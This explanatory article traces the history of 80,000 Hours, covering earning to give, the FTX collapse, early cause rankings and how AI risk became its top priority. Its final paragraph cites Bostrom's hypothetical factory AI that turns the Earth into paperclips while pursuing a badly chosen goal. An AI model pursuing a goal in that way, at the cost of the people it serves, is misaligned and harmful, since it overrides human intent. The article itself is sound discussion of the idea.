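# 80,000 Hours and its ranking of AI risk as the most pressing global problem

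## What 80,000 Hours is and the ideas behind its advice

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that gives people free advice on how to do the most good with their careers. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Benjamin Todd founded it in October 2011, when both were at Oxford. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Its staff write career guides, record a podcast, run a job board and advise people one to one. They also keep a ranked list of the world's most pressing problems, which risks from artificial intelligence have topped since 2016. 80,000 Hours says that by early 2026 its website had reached more than 10 million readers and its advisers had spoken to over 7,500 people. Philanthropic donations pay for the work.

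The founders began with their own predicament. They were about to graduate, wanted jobs that would pay the bills and do some good, and could find no careers advice that even tried to compare the options. They presented their early ideas in a lecture in February 2011. To their surprise several listeners changed their career plans entirely, and several asked them to start an organisation. It ran as a part-time project until 2012, when it hired a full-time team. At first it went by the name High Impact Careers. *New website on careers for optimal philanthropy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, introduced readers to the new name and to the early message that a banker could do more good than an aid worker. (The exact start depends on who is counting: EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, an entry on the movement's own discussion site, gives July 2011.)

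The new name refers to the hours in a career of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In an interview for EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd said the name was meant to convey how much depends on the choice of career, but conceded that it is a little misleading because a career is really a series of next steps.

Effective altruism was taking shape in Oxford at the same time. 80,000 Hours shared people and ideas with Giving What We Can, a sister group whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. In late 2011, the directors of the two groups voted to name the charity that would house them both the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the movement's name spread from there. 80,000 Hours shared a legal structure with its sister projects until April 2025.

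For most of its history, 80,000 Hours aimed its advice at talented graduates between about 20 and 40. It now gives the age range as 18 to 45, mainly in English-speaking countries. When Krithika Varagur, a Wall Street Journal reporter, tried the service for *Can your career help change the world?* (2021), an adviser told her in a half-hour video call that she didn't need to leave journalism, but that she might look for stories on large and little-known risks to humanity.

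### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is how much more good happens because a person took a job than would have happened if they hadn't. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* illustrates this with a bystander who pushes paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The victim comes round, but the bystander's poor technique causes permanent spinal damage. The bystander seems to have saved a life, but the paramedics would have managed a full recovery, so the bystander's counterfactual impact was to cause the injury.

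Replaceability applies the same idea to hiring. If a surgeon turns down a job, the hospital will probably hire someone else, who will perform many of the same operations. So a surgeon who saves 100 lives has a counterfactual impact of fewer than 100 lives.

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically close to zero, because someone else would do the work if they didn't. It withdrew that claim in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer who loses a skilled candidate may find nobody else suitable and leave the job empty, or may hire a runner-up who is much worse at it. If the first candidate accepts, the runner-up does something useful elsewhere, with further effects that are very hard to estimate. Even if a person's true effect is half the visible one, half of a large benefit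 or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours apologised for its earlier, simpler claim, worried that it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

Todd still makes a weaker, more defensible version of the argument. He told EconTalk that if the winning social network had never existed, another would have taken the market, so its founder deserves credit mainly for speeding things up. He added that even a small speed-up probably matters a good deal at that scale.

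### Scale, neglectedness, solvability and personal fit

The same reasoning applies to whole problem areas, meaning broad problems that a career can address, such as global health or AI risk. In its early years 80,000 Hours called them "causes". An extra worker adds the most in areas where little would have happened without them. To find these areas, 80,000 Hours compares problems on three factors, which it explains for beginners in *Want to do good?*, a chapter of its career guide.

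Scale is how much is at stake, and it matters because solving a tenth of a tiny problem achieves very little. In 2005 the BBC suggested that Britons could help keep the lights on by unplugging their phone chargers. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, calculated that if nobody ever left a charger plugged in again, Britain would save at most 0.01% of its personal power use. Insulating homes could easily save 750 times as much.

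Neglectedness is how little is being done about a problem. People take the easiest opportunities to help first, so later work is harder. The United States has over 850,000 doctors, so another one would find most of the easy opportunities to help already taken, whereas in poor countries about $5,000 can still save a life.

Solvability is how much additional effort on a problem would achieve. Scared Straight, an American programme, took young offenders into prisons to meet convicted criminals. The participants went on to commit fewer crimes, so the scheme looked like a success. But researchers then compared them with similar young people who had not taken part and found that the non-participants' offending had fallen further, so the programme had probably caused crime. One official estimate put the damage at more than $200 for every dollar spent. 80,000 Hours thinks this figure is too pessimistic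 but agrees that the scheme was a mistake.

After comparing problem areas, 80,000 Hours considers personal fit, meaning how well a person's abilities and motivation suit a given job, and this can change its recommendation. It once advised someone choosing between a senior post in international development and a junior one in emerging technology policy. Although it ranked emerging technology policy higher as a field, it recommended international development because the person suited the senior post better and could contribute perhaps 100 times as much from it.

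### Longtermism and existential risk

The scale of a problem depends on whose interests count. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority because so many people may live in it. An everyday example from the philosopher Derek Parfit supports this view. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later a child steps on it. Most people would say that the careless walker harmed the child, even though the child did not exist at the time.

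The argument in 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* has three premises: future people matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go. Few readers will dispute the first. The second follows from simple arithmetic, since 8 billion people a century for the 500 million years that Earth may remain habitable comes to about forty quadrillion. The third is the most doubtful, because it is hard to predict the effects of anything over a century, let alone a million years. 80,000 Hours is more confident about preventing extinction than about steering a surviving civilisation towards better values. It also acknowledges that some objections lower its confidence in the whole argument.

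Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A lasting worldwide tyranny could qualify, even if everyone survived. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* compares humanity's continued development of new technologies to repeatedly betting against a single number on a roulette wheel. The gambler nearly always wins, and most new technologies are beneficial, but each one brings a small chance of giving people more destructive power than they can handle.

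Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has advised 80,000 Hours, put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His rough guesses were 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. MacAskill, a close colleague of Ord's, estimated around 1%, though only for extinction. 80,000 Hours concedes that people who already thought these risks were large are more likely to study them. Its case for working on them doesn't depend on Ord's estimate or on longtermism. A 3% chance of extinction in a world of 10 billion people means 300 million expected deaths, probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause over the same century.

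### AGI, AI safety and AI governance

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess. An AGI would be able to play chess, do accounts and write software.

*The world's biggest problems*, by 80,000 Hours, explains the worry about such systems by comparing humans with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger and faster than people, but their survival depends on people, largely because people are more intelligent. Humans might end up in the same position relative to machines.

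People try to prevent this through two kinds of work. AI safety is technical work to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophic failures, like engineering a car's brakes and steering. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, like speed limits, driving tests and inspections for cars. Good brakes do not stop a driver from using a car as a weapon, which is one reason 80,000 Hours recommends careers in both.

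### Why the choice of problem counts for so much

80,000 Hours estimates that additional work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable in expectation than additional work on many familiar causes, such as education in rich countries, all else being equal. It therefore thinks that graduates who pick whichever issue they care about, as many careers advisers would suggest, miss out on most of the good they could do.

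The good that one more person can do on a problem depends on the problem's scale multiplied by its neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* assumes that returns to effort are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the people on a problem produces about the same amount of progress. If a problem has scale *S* and *R* people already work on it, total progress is worth about *S* × log *R*, and one more person adds about *S*/*R*. The 100th person on a problem therefore does about 100 times as much good as the 10,000th. If one problem is 100 times larger than another and also 100 times more neglected, an extra person does 10,000 times as much good there, provided the two are about equally solvable. 80,000 Hours sees strong arguments against acting on so large a number and suggests treating the spread between problems as more like 1,000-fold.

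It also reaches the figure in two steps, multiplying a person's impact by 10 to 100 for moving from a typical rich-country cause to global poverty, and by 10 to 100 again for moving from there to existential risk.

Data support the first step. Britain's health service will spend over $30,000 to give a patient one more year of healthy life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found that about $100 could do the same for an infant through the best global health charities. On those numbers, one career in the right charity does as much good as 300 in a typical rich-country role, although 80,000 Hours expects the gap to be smaller in a more careful comparison.

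No comparable evidence supports the second step. It depends on how much future people count, how likely the catastrophes are, and whether an extra researcher or official makes them less likely, and nobody can run trials on such catastrophes. The 100 to 1,000 range is the organisation's own estimate, and the upper end in particular is a judgement about these questions.

Personal fit is another reason not to read the range as a ranking of jobs. 80,000 Hours says a better-fitting opportunity may well give someone 100 times the impact, which is as large as the lower end of the gap between problems. A person who would be mediocre in AI safety and excellent in public health can therefore accept every premise and still choose public health. Critics whom Varagur cites made the related complaint that the movement favours fields like AI, which many workers can't enter, and gives too little attention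 to teaching and healthcare. 80,000 Hours would answer that it is advising the next person to join a field, and that teaching and healthcare in rich countries already have a great many people.

### How the priorities changed

If the choice of problem matters this much, a change of mind about the top problem should also change the careers advice, as it did at 80,000 Hours.

- 2011 to 2015: the organisation was known for earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job than one otherwise would in order to donate a large share of the income. From about 2015 it played this down in favour of direct work in research, advocacy and policy.
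- 2014 to 2016: it published its first lists of causes, and AI, which it had first written about in 2012, rose up them.
- 2016 to 2024: AI took first place, at first with numerical scores to support it, and the ranking came to shape which careers the organisation recommended.
- 2025 onwards: it turned its efforts to AGI and stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI. In September 2026 the careers menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* had nine paths under the heading of AI and eight others, and earning to give was still among the eight.

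## Earning to give and the retreat from it, 2011 to 2015

The idea of earning to give predates 80,000 Hours. In *History of Earning to Give II*, Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who was earning to give, traced it to a short discussion in a 1996 book by the philosopher Peter Unger. He credited Brian Tomasik with the first long treatment, a 2006 essay urging activists to consider making lots of money. 80,000 Hours publicised the idea in newspapers and on the BBC.

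### The banker and the aid worker

William MacAskill, who then went by the surname Crouch, argued for earning to give in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. He argued that a banker could earn well over £6 million in a career and, by giving away half, pay the wages of several charity workers. If a charity worker turned down a job, someone else would fill it, just as a hospital would hire another surgeon. Someone else would take the bank job too, but would probably keep the money. A donor can also fund the best charity in the world, while an aid worker can only work for a charity that is hiring.

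Replaceability reduces the aid worker's contribution far more than the banker's, which it barely affects. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) illustrates this with a graduate called Sophie. She can work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on $50,000 a year, or take a job that pays $150,000 and give away $100,000. She lives on the same amount either way, but her donations would pay for someone to do the charity job and for one more worker. As a charity doctor she might save ten lives a week, but the person hired in her place would save nine, so she would add only one.

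He then multiplied the advantages. Sophie funds two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the good from her own charity job would have happened without her. She therefore does 2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40 times as much good by donating.

MacAskill called these inputs conservative, but they are guesses, and the factor of ten matters most. For a graduate with an offer from one of the best charities, that factor drops out and the result falls to 4. If she is also so good that the charity could not replace her, it falls to 2. Even the 2 depends on charities being short of money, since a charity that has funds but can't find good people to hire gains little from another donation. MacAskill stated this assumption in a February 2013 article for the business site Quartz, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, where he described the charitable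 sector as "people-rich but money-poor", but 80,000 Hours abandoned it two years later.

According to the Quartz article, a career in finance typically paid over $10 million and one in nonprofits about $2.5 million, so a financier who gave away half could fund two nonprofit workers and still live on twice what either earned. MacAskill thought the choice of charity mattered even more. Training a guide dog for one blind person cost about $40,000, while curing someone of trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, cost less than $25.

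### How many lives a banker could save

In 2011 MacAskill's headline figure was that a banker could save 10,000 lives by donating half their pay. *Should I Quit and Become a Banker?* (Keen, 2011) quoted the BBC's report of his calculation, which took typical pay in investment banking, halved it, and divided by the cost of treating tuberculosis in the developing world. Half of the £6 million in pay is £3 million, so saving a life would have cost about £300.

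The estimated cost of saving a life has risen a good deal since. In *Should students become bankers to end poverty?*, a 2013 article for a Manchester student newspaper, Dumitriu used £1,500, a figure from GiveWell's research on malaria nets. He calculated that a banker at the bottom of the range, with career earnings of £8 million, could save 4,000 lives by living on £50,000 a year and giving away the remaining £6 million. A 2015 news story, Lausanne Movement's *Young, Smart and Want to Save Lives?*, put the cost at around $3,340 a life. The current guide, 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, quotes Kaufman's estimate of about $5,000.

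At $5,000 a life, the £3 million from 2011 (about $4.7 million at the exchange rate of the time) would save about 940 people, less than a tenth of the number in the headlines. The financier in the Quartz article would save 1,000 over a career, and Sophie would save 20 a year. These are still remarkable numbers for one person. The higher cost per life doesn't affect the comparison with aid work, which depends on how many salaries a donor can pay, but it weakens the reply to critics who said that bankers do harm.

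### "Banker vs. Aid Worker"

80,000 Hours launched earning to give with a press campaign called "Banker vs. Aid Worker". The timing was provocative, since the blog post came out three years after the financial crisis, on the day that the High Pay Commission, a British inquiry, attacked executives' salaries. The press text told people who wanted to make a difference to "Become a banker. An ethical banker." It said that a philanthropic banker's donations might help ten times as many people as an aid worker could.

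On 22 November 2011 MacAskill defended earning to give on BBC Radio 4's morning news programme *Today*, alongside Ian Hislop, editor of the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, who had made a documentary about Victorian bankers. According to *Today Show*, 80,000 Hours' own account of the interview, the presenter John Humphrys objected that by this logic everyone should become a banker and nobody should work for a charity. MacAskill answered that 80,000 Hours was not that persuasive, and that so many people wanted jobs at aid charities that the campaign would hardly cause a shortage. The reply is sound as far as it goes, because the advice was meant for one additional graduate, given what everyone else was already doing. It also means that the advice has to change when other people's behaviour does.

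Humphrys also said that he knew many people who wanted lucrative careers but few who wanted to give the money away, and he wondered whether young altruists would keep their ideals as they got older. 80,000 Hours relied on its community to sustain those ideals, since friends who have made the same commitment help each other stick to it. Students are also used to living on little, so it is easier for them to commit part of a future salary than for an established banker to cut back. Hislop thought it might be better to work on today's bankers. MacAskill agreed that this was worth doing, and added that altruists might make better bankers than people driven by greed.

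The campaign brought in recruits, and in *Wall St charity and saving the world* (Practical Ethics, 2013), MacAskill reported that some were able to give six-figure sums within their first year and a half of work. But it also gave people an impression that the organisation spent years trying to undo. Soon after the launch, 80,000 Hours complained that many people had misunderstood its central message.

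In 2013, the Washington Post profiled several people who were earning to give, including Jason Trigg, who worked in finance. GiveWell welcomed the idea as "one option among many". The New York Times columnist David Brooks warned that people whose daily conduct is far from their ideals come to resemble that conduct: "You will become more hedge fund, less malaria." In its reply, 80,000 Hours accepted that psychological research supports part of this, because people take on the habits of those around them. It thought that altruists could protect themselves by choosing the right firm, spending their free time with other altruists and publicly declaring how much they meant to give. It also repeated that earning to give was the best path for only a fraction of people.

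The evidence on drift was thin then and is only a little better now. 80,000 Hours says that over ten years it has seen a lot of people stick to their plans, but people who quietly stop donating are probably less likely to stay in touch with it.

### Jobs that do harm

In the first comment under MacAskill's 2011 post, a reader called Anthony Drinkwater applied the same argument to a hit man instead of a banker. He wrote that a hit man earns more than a banker, that someone else would take the contract if the hit man refused it, and that a hit man can also give to the very best causes. He asked whether the hit man could join 80,000 Hours.

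MacAskill replied with the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a person may cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good. A banker whose trades hurt somebody does not need the harm to make money and would gladly avoid it, whereas a hit man is paid to kill. Drinkwater objected that drunk drivers don't aim to hurt anyone either. MacAskill answered that drunk drivers aren't pursuing a much greater good.

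MacAskill went further in the academic paper, arguing that donating from a "morally controversial" career, such as one in petrochemicals, arms or some kinds of finance, is often better than donating from a harmless one that pays less. Suppose Sophie takes an engineering job at a petrochemical company. If she refused, someone who cared less about the climate would do it instead. As long as emissions are no higher with her in the job, nobody is worse off, and the people who benefit from her donations are better off. Even the people whom climate change harms most would want her to take the job if they understood the situation.

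A job is harder to justify when the altruist changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat can make food prices less stable for the poor, and a different trader would have made different trades that hurt different people. For these cases MacAskill relied on the doctrine of double effect and required the benefit to be much larger than the harm. He supported the general claim with historical cases. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx.

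MacAskill refused to extend the argument to careers he called reprehensible, such as contract killing or child trafficking. He said a morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring themselves to do such work, and anyone who did would discredit earning to give. In July 2015 a critic disputed both reasons in *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work*, published in Practical Ethics. The critic argued that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, citing Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord who built houses and schools. Bankers also had a poor reputation after 2008, so by the same reasoning they would discredit earning to give too. The critic concluded that replaceability by itself sets no limit on what a person may do.

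That seems right, although MacAskill had never relied on replaceability alone. The critic set aside MacAskill's point about intention, which is most of the difference between the banker and the hit man. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested drawing the line at gross violations of people's rights. The critic asked him to imagine ten hit men who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own.

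The critic also argued, more practically, that donors tend to overestimate the good they do on balance. The lives a donation saves are fairly easy to count, but the harm one bank employee does is very hard to estimate and feels like everybody's responsibility. According to Dumitriu, 80,000 Hours estimated that Goldman Sachs would have to cause 5% of all deaths in the world before the harm outweighed the good done by an employee who gave away half their pay. But that threshold falls as the cost of saving a life rises, and a count of deaths leaves out lost homes and jobs, which were most people's complaint against the banks in 2011.

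80,000 Hours has since moved closer to the critics' position. It now says that doing harm "for the greater good" is almost never a good idea, and that readers who think they are the exception almost certainly aren't. It recommends earning to give only in jobs that are socially neutral or positive. That rules out much of what MacAskill defended in the paper.

### The retreat of 2015

In August 2014, 80,000 Hours staff attended the movement's conference in San Francisco and found that many attendees, who should have known the organisation best, saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours says this association put off people who would otherwise have been interested. By the time of the conference, it was also publishing its first lists of causes and wanted people to work on them directly.

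In July 2015 MacAskill wrote a correction for 80,000 Hours. He had asked the team what share of altruistic graduates from a good university, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Benjamin Todd said 20%, Rob Wiblin 10%, and Roman Duda and MacAskill 15%, for a median of 15%. He warned that this was only a straw poll. The team thought most people should do other things, such as politics, policy, research, starting companies or charities, and working for organisations that do a lot of good.

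MacAskill also admitted that the organisation had "led with the idea of earning to give very heavily as a marketing strategy". In a clarification added after an argument on Facebook, he said that staff had often used the banker to illustrate their advice and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to write only about that example, but had not set out to mislead anyone. He regretted not having foreseen how well the idea would stick. The journalists had not invented it, however, as he acknowledged in the same post that 80,000 Hours used to believe that at least a large proportion of people should earn to give.

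His main reason for the change was that good projects no longer seemed short of money. Organisations in the movement were reporting that the right people were harder to find than funds. Some of those earning to give could already pay several salaries each. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, meant to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years and would need capable people to spend them well. Even AI safety research, a tiny field a couple of years before, had millions of dollars from Elon Musk and from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is today the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

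This undermines the banker argument's assumption that a donation pays for extra workers. If a charity has money but lacks workers, a graduate who could do the work well helps it more by working there than by donating. MacAskill also argued from neglectedness that, because many people will only do good in a way that suits a job they already enjoy, and earning to give is ideal for them, someone willing to do anything should look for work that fewer people are willing to do.

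MacAskill hedged this heavily. The shortage of people might be temporary, and the right share depended on the cause. Anyone who thought it was best to give cash to the very poor should want more donors, because cash transfers can absorb a great deal of money. The critic at Practical Ethics welcomed the change but was puzzled that MacAskill, who had changed his mind only about what charities were short of, did not mention the harm that banks might do among his reasons.

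### Hurford's reply

Peter Hurford, an active member of the movement, thought 15% was far too low and suggested 50%, or even 80%, for the movement as a whole. Hurford based this on how much money one more charity worker could use and how many donors it would take to supply it.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets, had two full-time staff and could use about $5 million more, or $2.5 million per employee. People earning to give were donating an average of $9,500 a year on one survey's figures, so it would take 263 of them to provide the $2.5 million for one employee. On that basis, 99.6% of people should earn to give. GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers, was at the opposite extreme. On the lowest estimate it could use $40,000 per member of staff, and donors hoped to give $56,000 a year soon, so one donor could support 1.4 workers. Hurford put the share of donors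 in that case at 29%, but one donor to 1.4 workers is about 42%, which strengthens Hurford's argument.

Most charities, unlike the Against Malaria Foundation, mainly need money for salaries. Hurford allowed $50,000 a year for each worker. If only 15% of people are donors, each donor has to support nearly six workers, at about $280,000 a year (Hurford said over $330,000). Hardly anyone was giving that much. If each donor gave a more realistic $50,000 a year, each worker would need one donor, so 50% of people would have to be donors.

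The weak point in Hurford's argument is the assumption that donors have to pay for everyone who isn't a donor. 80,000 Hours wanted many of the other 85% to go into politics, policy and academic research, where governments and universities pay the wages. Allowing for that brings the figure down, though probably not as far as 15%. The two sides also had different people in mind, since the staff had answered for graduates who would consider any career, while Hurford was thinking of a movement full of people who already had ordinary jobs and could give more.

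The real disagreement was over whether money was short, and Hurford had a point. Three people had told Hurford they were surprised that certain projects were still looking for funding. In 2016 MacAskill stood by the 15% but worried about overcorrection. Only 10% of the people at that year's conference planned to earn to give in the long term. When 80,000 Hours informally polled the movement's organisations, they described themselves as only slightly shorter of people than of money, a much smaller difference than the 2015 post had suggested. Graduates who chose direct work later faced stiff competition for jobs.

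### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous person to earn to give, made his fortune after 80,000 Hours had turned away from the idea. He founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with the stated goal of giving the proceeds away. *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* (Hoffower, 2022) put his fortune at $26 billion, most of which he had pledged to donate. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a model. He had donated to the organisation early in his career, and FTX later gave money to the group of charities that 80,000 Hours belonged to.

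In April 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) released a long podcast interview with Sam Bankman-Fried. Its introduction compared a guaranteed $1 billion for charity with a 10% chance of $15 billion, and recommended the gamble because its expected value is $1.5 billion. The reasoning was that a rich person has little use for a second billion, whereas charities can go on using money for much longer. But $15 billion would probably not do fifteen times as much good as $1 billion, and that alone could make the gamble a bad one. Anyone who takes such gambles through an exchange may also be risking other people's savings. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, later published clarifications about diminishing returns and risk.

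FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. A US court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA* had the impression that Bankman-Fried still thinks he made the right call and got unlucky.

In his academic paper, MacAskill had discussed corruption as the danger that rich donors would end up keeping their money. One remedy he proposed was for donors to announce their plans so widely that backing out would embarrass them. Bankman-Fried had announced his plans to the world's press. A public promise may well stop donors from spending the money on themselves, but it does nothing to stop them from doing wrong to have more to give, and might even encourage it.

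80,000 Hours rewrote much of its advice after FTX collapsed. It reported that it had become more sceptical of highly ambitious earning to give, cut back its language about maximising, and started to vet more carefully the people it featured (80,000 Hours, 2023). It thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace "naive maximising" had contributed to the collapse. Todd, writing for himself in *My updates after FTX*, also thought significant changes were warranted.

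### Earning to give in 2026

The current 80,000 Hours guide defines earning to give more narrowly than the 2011 campaign did. The person must believe the job is morally neutral or positive, and they typically give away 20% to 50% of their salary. 80,000 Hours says this is not its top recommendation for most people. It suggests earning to give to people who are very good at a well-paid job and have no equally good way to work on a problem directly, and to people who already have such a job and don't want to leave. The path also suits people who are unsure which problem matters most, since donors can switch causes far more easily than specialists can.

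The organisation is unsure how strongly to recommend trying to get extremely rich, but it doesn't rule this out because some people could donate hundreds of times as much that way. For people who do try, it recommends finding advisers strong-willed enough to confront them, setting up formal corporate governance, and preferably letting others help decide where the money goes. It has few such worries about accountants, engineers or doctors.

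Even readers who want to do something else can use earning to give as a benchmark. They can estimate the most they could earn in a harmless job they would be good at, how much of it they would donate and what those donations would achieve, then compare that with what another career would achieve.

Kaufman is now the guide's main example. As a software engineer at Google he could earn $250,000 and give away half, nearly enough to pay two chief executives of small charities. He and his wife, Julia Wise, have donated about $2 million. In 2022 he left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. The couple now give much less and expect to do most of their good through their work.

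## The first lists of causes and the rise of AI, 2014 to 2016

While journalists were still writing about its bankers, 80,000 Hours was working out which problems people should tackle directly. In January 2014, its *Which cause is most effective?* scored eleven problems chosen by staff for importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, which it later called scale, solvability and neglectedness. A 5 meant very high compared with the other causes, a 3 meant average and a 1 meant low.

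| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Improving decision-making | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Immigration reform | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Geoengineering research | 2 | 3 | 4 |
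| Biomedical research | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Economic empowerment of the developing world | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The staff called the list "informed guesses" and warned that the numbers "do not correspond to any scale", so a 4 was not twice a 2. A scoring system with a fixed scale came later. There was also no rule for combining the columns. Adding them up would move research policy from fourth to sixth, while multiplying them gives the published order except that research policy and factory farming change places. But the staff said they had applied the framework intuitively and then discussed the results with colleagues, so the scores are better read as a summary of their opinions than as a calculation. Biomedical research got a 2 for importance in the table and a 2.5 in the text below it.

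### Why catastrophic risks came third

The top two causes were prioritisation research, the study of which causes do the most good, and promoting effective altruism, which meant finding more people and money to act on that research. The staff knew of only three major organisations doing prioritisation research, on annual budgets under $2 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in philanthropy and government aid depended on the answer. They thought promoting effective altruism would bring more people and money to whichever cause turned out to be best, and estimated that every dollar spent on GiveWell and Giving What We Can had moved more than $7 to high-priority work.

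Global catastrophic risks are unlikely but very damaging threats to society's future. The staff's main examples of work on them were watching for pandemics, tracking asteroids and campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons. They mentioned AI only when describing an "unusual view" that they took seriously, which was that some of the worst risks would come from technologies that didn't exist yet. They named synthetic biology, distributed manufacturing and AGI.

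Catastrophic risks got full marks for uncrowdedness, partly because the top foundations spent only 0.1% of their resources on them. They lost the most points on tractability, because nobody could say with much confidence what would reduce them. Research might make things worse, since someone studying the dangers of synthetic biology could discover a new way to cause harm. Better disaster planning and asteroid tracking were more straightforward, but GiveWell had found that asteroid tracking had little room for more money. A higher tractability score alone would probably not have put catastrophic risks first, because the staff also gave them a 4 for importance, doubting that working on these risks directly was the best way to improve the long-run future.

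80,000 Hours or its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, already worked on both of the top causes. The staff admitted that this might bias them, but argued that they had chosen the work because they thought it mattered most. They worried more that they might keep rating these causes highly in the future because they had already put so much into them. Their argument is a fair explanation of the overlap, but it gives little reason to trust the scores. The staff had discussed the list mainly with researchers at the parent charity, who had chosen the same work.

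The staff also gave eight alternative rankings based on different assumptions. Promoting effective altruism appears near the top of all eight, which the staff took as a good sign for their method. Catastrophic risks appear near the top of only two. They fall from near the top for anyone who gives less weight to future generations, doubts that the future will be good, wants to be fairly certain of helping, or puts more trust in common sense. This broad category, which included AI, ranked third out of eleven on the main 2014 list, but that position depended heavily on the staff's assumptions.

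### The four big challenges

*The four big challenges*, a later and much simpler 80,000 Hours page, named the causes with the most support in the organisation's community: extreme global poverty, factory farming, global catastrophic risks, and working out how to make the greatest impact. The page has no date, but it recommends *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that become far more intelligent than people.

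80,000 Hours, which had earlier treated AI as one example among several, now wrote that it might not be the most immediately pressing issue, but that it could be especially dangerous compared with biological threats, nuclear threats and runaway climate change, and was one of the most neglected. Only a handful of researchers were working to reduce the risk, with a couple of million dollars in funding, while tens of thousands of computer scientists were making machines more powerful and autonomous.

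80,000 Hours introduced the four challenges as huge and also "especially solvable, or especially neglected", and AI qualified as neglected. It did not return to the objection that had held catastrophic risks back in January 2014, though nobody knew any better than before whether an extra researcher could make advanced AI safer. The best reply to that objection is that when only a handful of people are working on a problem, one more can help find out whether it is solvable. This point was already in the 2014 list, which applied it to catastrophic risks in general but counted it towards their importance.

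### Bostrom, famous names and Open Philanthropy

The staff had known the arguments about AI for years by then. Benjamin Todd said in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that they were aware of the issue very early, partly because they happened to meet Bostrom in Oxford. The argument at the time was very general. Computing power was growing and would eventually be enough for human-level AI, which would be a huge deal even if it took 50 years.

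In *The history of 80,000 Hours*, an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd said he campaigned on climate change as a student, then heard Toby Ord talk about the most cost-effective charities and signed the Giving What We Can pledge soon afterwards. He also said that one reason for starting 80,000 Hours was to have an organisation that could talk prominently about existential risk, while Giving What We Can kept its focus on poverty. In 2012 some of the group were very keen on this, but others were not. Rob Wiblin remembered "very heated discussions", in which many people argued for the kind of well-tested charity that GiveWell recommends.

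*Superintelligence* did not introduce the staff to the idea of AI risk, although Todd lists its publication among the things that made them act on it. In *The four big challenges*, 80,000 Hours cited public statements by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates to show that people were coming round to the cause, but Todd mentions none of these statements when he explains what changed his mind. None of the three was an AI researcher, so their support was weak evidence that the danger was real. It probably did more to make the idea respectable. Todd recalled that the idea seemed strange around 2014, and mentioned that Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

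Open Philanthropy, then run jointly by GiveWell and Good Ventures, looked into the question more thoroughly and set out its reasons for concern in August 2015, in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The report was a "shallow overview", Open Philanthropy's first and quickest kind of investigation, though its staff had been reading and talking about AI for several years. They called *Superintelligence* the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it. Bostrom worried that a machine could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal too well. In one of his examples, an AI managing a factory is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips.

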